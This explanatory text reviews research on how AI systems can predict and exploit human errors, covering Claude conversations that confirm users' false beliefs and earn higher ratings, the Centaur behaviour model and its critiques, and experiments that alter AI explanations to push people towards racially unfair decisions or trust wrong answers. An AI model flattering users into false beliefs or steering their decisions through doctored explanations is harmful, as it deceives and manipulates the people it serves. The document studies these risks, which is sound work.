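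The team rated each conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It separately counted signs that this had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The first column of rates below comes from Anthropic's summary, and the second is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
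|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | the user relies on the AI for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | the user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes moderate cases, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. The column probably undercounts, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

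These rates are rough estimates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe still counted as close. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,300 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for the whole measured rate for beliefs.

Moderate or severe potential was much more common on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs most often arose when Claude agreed with something the user already thought. Users usually asked for this agreement or for instructions, and Claude, which had been given no hidden aim, provided them.

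Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement.

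The approval formula predicts this pattern. Users who noticed a harm rated the conversation lower, often after sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Those who came to believe something false had no reason to complain, so training a model on their ratings would reward it for misleading them. As with Sabour's advisers, satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

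The ratings don't prove that people prefer distorted advice. Users chose which conversations to rate, and each rating applied to the whole conversation, so they may have liked its warmth or practical help elsewhere in it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The share of rated conversations with distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to discuss personal problems had changed.

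The team also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large sets. If it favoured distorting replies, they should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew. Their share hardly changed, which suggests that the reward model did little to favour or discourage them. It had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have removed the bias that raw thumbs-up ratings would have introduced. Asking users to rate the same conversation again a few weeks later could capture some of the regret that immediate ratings miss, but not the false beliefs that users still hold.

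## Predicting human errors where records are few

A system has to predict an error before it can exploit it, and the best predictions so far rest on large numbers of records. Each of the original Maia models learned from 12 million chess games, and the two-button adversary learned from about 48,000 choices people had made in the same task. Few other decisions leave records like these. Most people choose a mortgage or a medical treatment only a few times in their lives, and the records usually show what they picked but not what else they considered.

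Researchers have tried three ways around the shortage of records. Some train a single model of human behavior on many different experiments and hope it will also work on new ones. Some use language models in place of human participants. Others pay a few hundred people to do one task and fit a small model to the results.

### Centaur and Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They compiled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as a transcript that gives the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

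Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that had already learned a great deal about people and the world from ordinary text. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on the transcripts. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. The model read whole transcripts, but the training scored only its predictions of the participants' responses, so it learned to predict choices rather than the wording of instructions. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

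The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the choices people actually made, calculated from the published losses. The last column shows models that psychologists designed for the particular kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
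| Three options, where similar training tasks had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. But Binz and colleagues gave each of those models one set of parameters for everybody, while psychologists normally fit them to each person separately. In the three-option task, the psychologists' model used parameters from a two-option task and did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, so Centaur's large lead there is partly due to a weak baseline.

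The logical reasoning questions were based on the US law school admission test, whose questions have five options. If these did too, giving every option an equal chance would have scored 20%, slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning clearly improved Llama's predictions, but an exploiter would gain little from predictions this weak. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other kinds of experiment from outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that it predicted behaviour well in all of them.

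### Does Centaur use the task or only the person's habits?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict many of them without considering the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the psychologists' models when its input contained only a person's earlier choices. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when its input left out the earlier choices.

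Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. It always did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding had removed.

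They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false instruction to always press J is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed that the participant did not always press J, so anyone predicting the next choice would be right to ignore it. The test with only the choices is more convincing, since it shows how much of Centaur's success on some tasks could come from habits alone.

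The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about these results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told the site that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, provide a broader test. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the transcripts for eight of them, across 27 experiments. To measure what a model kept, they compared its loss with that of random guessing:

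information kept = (loss from guessing − loss with parts removed) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full text)

With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, it keeps 0.20 / 0.24, or about 84%, of its improvement over guessing. Oh and Gobet found the same average when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced what people had seen and the feedback they had received with vague phrases such as "some points", the average fell to −12%. With only the choices left, it was −26%.

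This is good evidence that the models use the content of a task, and that Xie and Zhu's finding doesn't hold for most experiments. But missing information may not explain all of the collapse. A model that merely lacked information could score zero by giving every option an equal chance. These models scored below zero, probably in part because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in their training.

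Oh and Gobet's results on new tasks matter more for exploitation than those on familiar ones. On familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered, and a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the eight models they compared most closely scored 36% to 45% on the measure in the table above. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best language model without fine-tuning, which scored 42%. Training on 160 experiments therefore lets even a small model make accurate predictions for new participants in those experiments, but gives a much smaller and less reliable advantage in other experiments.

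As far as the records show, nobody in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment, so a model can't learn from the data whether someone who gives up early in one task also does so in another. Adding more participants won't fix this. An exploiter would need records of the same people in two domains to learn how to predict a person's mistakes in one from their behaviour in the other.

### A model without human limits

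Some critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious objection for psychologists, but an exploiter can use a correct prediction without knowing why it is correct.

Bowers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human cognition, and that it behaves very differently from a person after simple changes to an experiment. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics' tests in which Centaur recalled far too many digits for a human and responded at superhuman speed.

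Suppose a program is designed to overload a customer's memory with a long list of fees. It needs an estimate of how many fees the customer can keep in mind. If its model of the customer retains every fee, the model will predict no mistakes, and the program will not detect this way to exploit the customer. Centaur may predict memory errors well in experiments that resemble its training data, which include memory tasks. But it has no memory limit of its own that would produce the right errors in other settings.

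### Language models in place of participants

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating that person's behavior for a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a task in which one button gives a reward more often than the other until the two swap without warning. If someone presses the first button 50 times and then the second 50 times, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the same rule is used to generate the choices, it presses the first button forever. The rule's one wrong prediction is also the most important, because it misses the person's change of mind.

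Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in three tasks, feeding its choices back into its input:

- In the button task, it reversed its preference only weakly after the swap. In some runs it never changed buttons, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the fine-tuning behaved more like a normal learner, although its predictions were worse.
- In the horizon task, people get either one free choice or six. With six, they explore more at first, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference.
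- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had no training on this test. It made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on the horizon task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its average reward was 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Both results can be true because a simulated player can earn a human-like total while making its good and bad choices at different moments from a person. An average is enough to predict how much a group will earn, but a program designed to profit from early exploration must predict when it happens.

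The models' errors don't all go in the same direction, so a designer can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment. Centaur recalls more than people do in one kind of test and makes more mistakes than they do in another. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Gemini-1.5 was much easier than people to steer between two buttons, but the profit-seeking trustee earned less from it than from people. Someone who had used this model as a stand-in for people would have far overestimated the effect of the first attack on them and underestimated the effect of the second.

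Commercial chatbots may be especially poor stand-ins for people. Developers train a language model to continue ordinary text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant, a step called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, which succeeds Psych-101 and contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. According to Oh and Gobet's summary of its main result, post-training makes models match human behaviour less well, whatever their size or family. This is plausible because developers reward an assistant for avoiding the mistakes that a simulated person ought to make.

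Simulated participants are safer as a source of ideas that researchers then test on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories of how people choose between pairs of options. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and report that theories from simulated data can hold for humans. An exploiter with limited access to people could likewise use simulation to narrow thousands of possible tactics to a few, then try only those on people.

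### Altering explanations to steer decisions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, needed far less data because they focused on single tasks. Participants judged whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and an explanation listing how much each piece of information had counted for or against that recommendation.

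The researchers first paid 272 people to make 15 decisions each, about 4,100 in all. For each task, they fitted a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation, the explanation, and the product of the case and the explanation. The product represented how an explanation draws attention to some facts.

They then kept the recommendation fixed and searched for the explanation most likely to lead people to a chosen decision. The scores in the explanation still had to add up in favour of the recommendation. For example, if the AI recommends "over $50,000", its explanation might give +0.5 for education, +0.2 for working hours and −0.1 for age, a total of +0.6. An adversary who wanted people to reject the recommendation could instead show +0.1, +0.2 and −0.2, which still total +0.1 but make the case for a high income look much weaker.

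The harmful version was designed to make people's decisions unfair, meaning that the rate of false positives (such as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend) or false negatives would differ between groups. For defendants, the target was "will reoffend" if the person was Black and "will not reoffend" if the person was white. A total of 310 new participants saw the altered explanations, and 603 saw ordinary ones from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME.

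| Task | People used to fit the model | Model's accuracy | Unfairness with altered explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | more in false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | more in false positives (p < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | more in false negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | borderline in false positives (p < 0.1) |

Three of the eight possible comparisons (two kinds of error in four tasks) were significant, which is more than chance would normally produce. The attack also worked on biased text, where the human model was right only 65% of the time. Modest accuracy can be enough if the model correctly predicts which way a change will push people.

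Li and Yin also used the same human models to help people, by setting the target to a better estimate of the right answer, which combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgements. With 276 further participants, the altered explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

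Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation, but they did not ask participants whether the explanations seemed wrong. Participants rated six qualities, including usefulness, transparency and trust. The altered explanations scored about the same as the ordinary ones, except that people judging toxic text trusted the AI significantly less when they saw altered explanations than when they saw LIME's. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The ratings show that satisfaction surveys would probably miss such an attack, but they don't measure how many people had doubts.

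When Li and Yin gathered their first data, they showed some people explanations with parts randomly hidden or exaggerated. This probably helped the method succeed, because the human model had examples of how people respond to distorted explanations before the search began to produce them. The experiment doesn't show how much this mattered, or how much the human model itself contributed. Li and Yin could have tested the model's contribution by showing another group explanations distorted by hand in the same direction. If those had worked as well, an attacker would not need the 272 people.

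### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested an attack that used no human model. They asked a language model to write convincing explanations for answers to exam questions. Each of 205 people saw 40 questions, 10 with a right answer and 30 with a wrong one. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

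In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied on the explanation. In those cases, their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that people who rely on explanations can't tell when the answer is wrong. But the comparison leaves out many of those who could, because someone who recognised a mistake would tend to say they had relied on their own knowledge. When people said that, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Over all the questions, people trusted right answers more by only about 0.37 points.

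The averages also hide large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Hard | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Business and management | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Politics and history | 3.7 | 5.0 |

On easy questions, many people noticed that something was wrong. On hard questions and in medicine, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. Most people can't check a medical claim from memory, but they can follow a short logical argument and look for the faulty step, so the attack seems to rely mainly on people's lack of knowledge. People aged 18 to 24 lowered their trust by 0.14 points when an answer was wrong, while those with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered it by nearly 0.6.

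Fan and colleagues counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detected attack. This measure is rough because a person can distrust a right answer or give a wrong one a cautious 4. They also ranked combinations of style and content, and those near the top often cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Each of the 126 combinations had only about 65 ratings, so chance probably decided some of the ranking. The advantage of citations across most subjects is better evidence than the ranking.

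Participants rated their trust but made no decision, so the results don't show how many would have acted on a wrong answer. The results do suggest that an attacker who only wants to make a false answer believable can often do so without a model of human behaviour. Li and Yin had the harder task of pushing people towards different decisions for different groups while the AI's recommendation stayed the same, and predicting how people respond to each change helps with that.

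### Why accurate predictions can mislead an exploiter

The two-button adversary did worse with people than in simulation, possibly because its search had found reward sequences for which its human model wrongly predicted people's choices. Researchers usually judge human models by average accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a search will find such errors.

Suppose that a company has 1,000 possible sales messages and a human model that predicts how many people will buy after reading each one:

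| Messages | Predicted to buy | Really buy |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary ones | 10% | 10% |
| 10 effective ones | 40% | 40% |
| 10 strange ones, unlike anything in the data | 60% | 10% |

The model's average error is only half a percentage point, which would look excellent in any ordinary test. But a program that picks the message with the highest prediction will always choose a strange one. The predicted purchase rate for that message is 60%, while the actual rate is 10%, no higher than for an ordinary message. The model also correctly identifies ten messages that would have worked four times as well, but the program doesn't pick them because their predicted rates are lower.

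A more thorough search makes this worse. A program that looked at 100 of the 1,000 messages, chosen at random, would have about a 35% chance of avoiding all the strange ones, while a program that looked at every message would be certain to find them. The two-button adversary had only four possible moves on each trial, and conversation allows far more. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has tested whether models trained on Psych-101 can predict behaviour when outcomes are more extreme than any in the data. An adversary free to choose the rewards would have good reason to try such outcomes.

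A designer can limit the damage by keeping the search close to recorded situations, as Hong and colleagues did in their cooking game, or by collecting responses to deliberately unusual ones, as Li and Yin did. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen tactic on people. If the company showed its strange message to 20 customers, it would expect 12 to buy but see only about two do so. It could then discard the message, correct the model and search again.

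Small effects are much harder to find this way. To tell a message that persuades 12% of people from one that persuades 10%, the company would need to show each to nearly 4,000 people. An exploiter with few records but some access to real people can therefore find large, common weaknesses with relatively few trials. Finding subtle weaknesses, or those peculiar to one person, still requires either many trials or a model of human behavior that works in situations it wasn't trained on.
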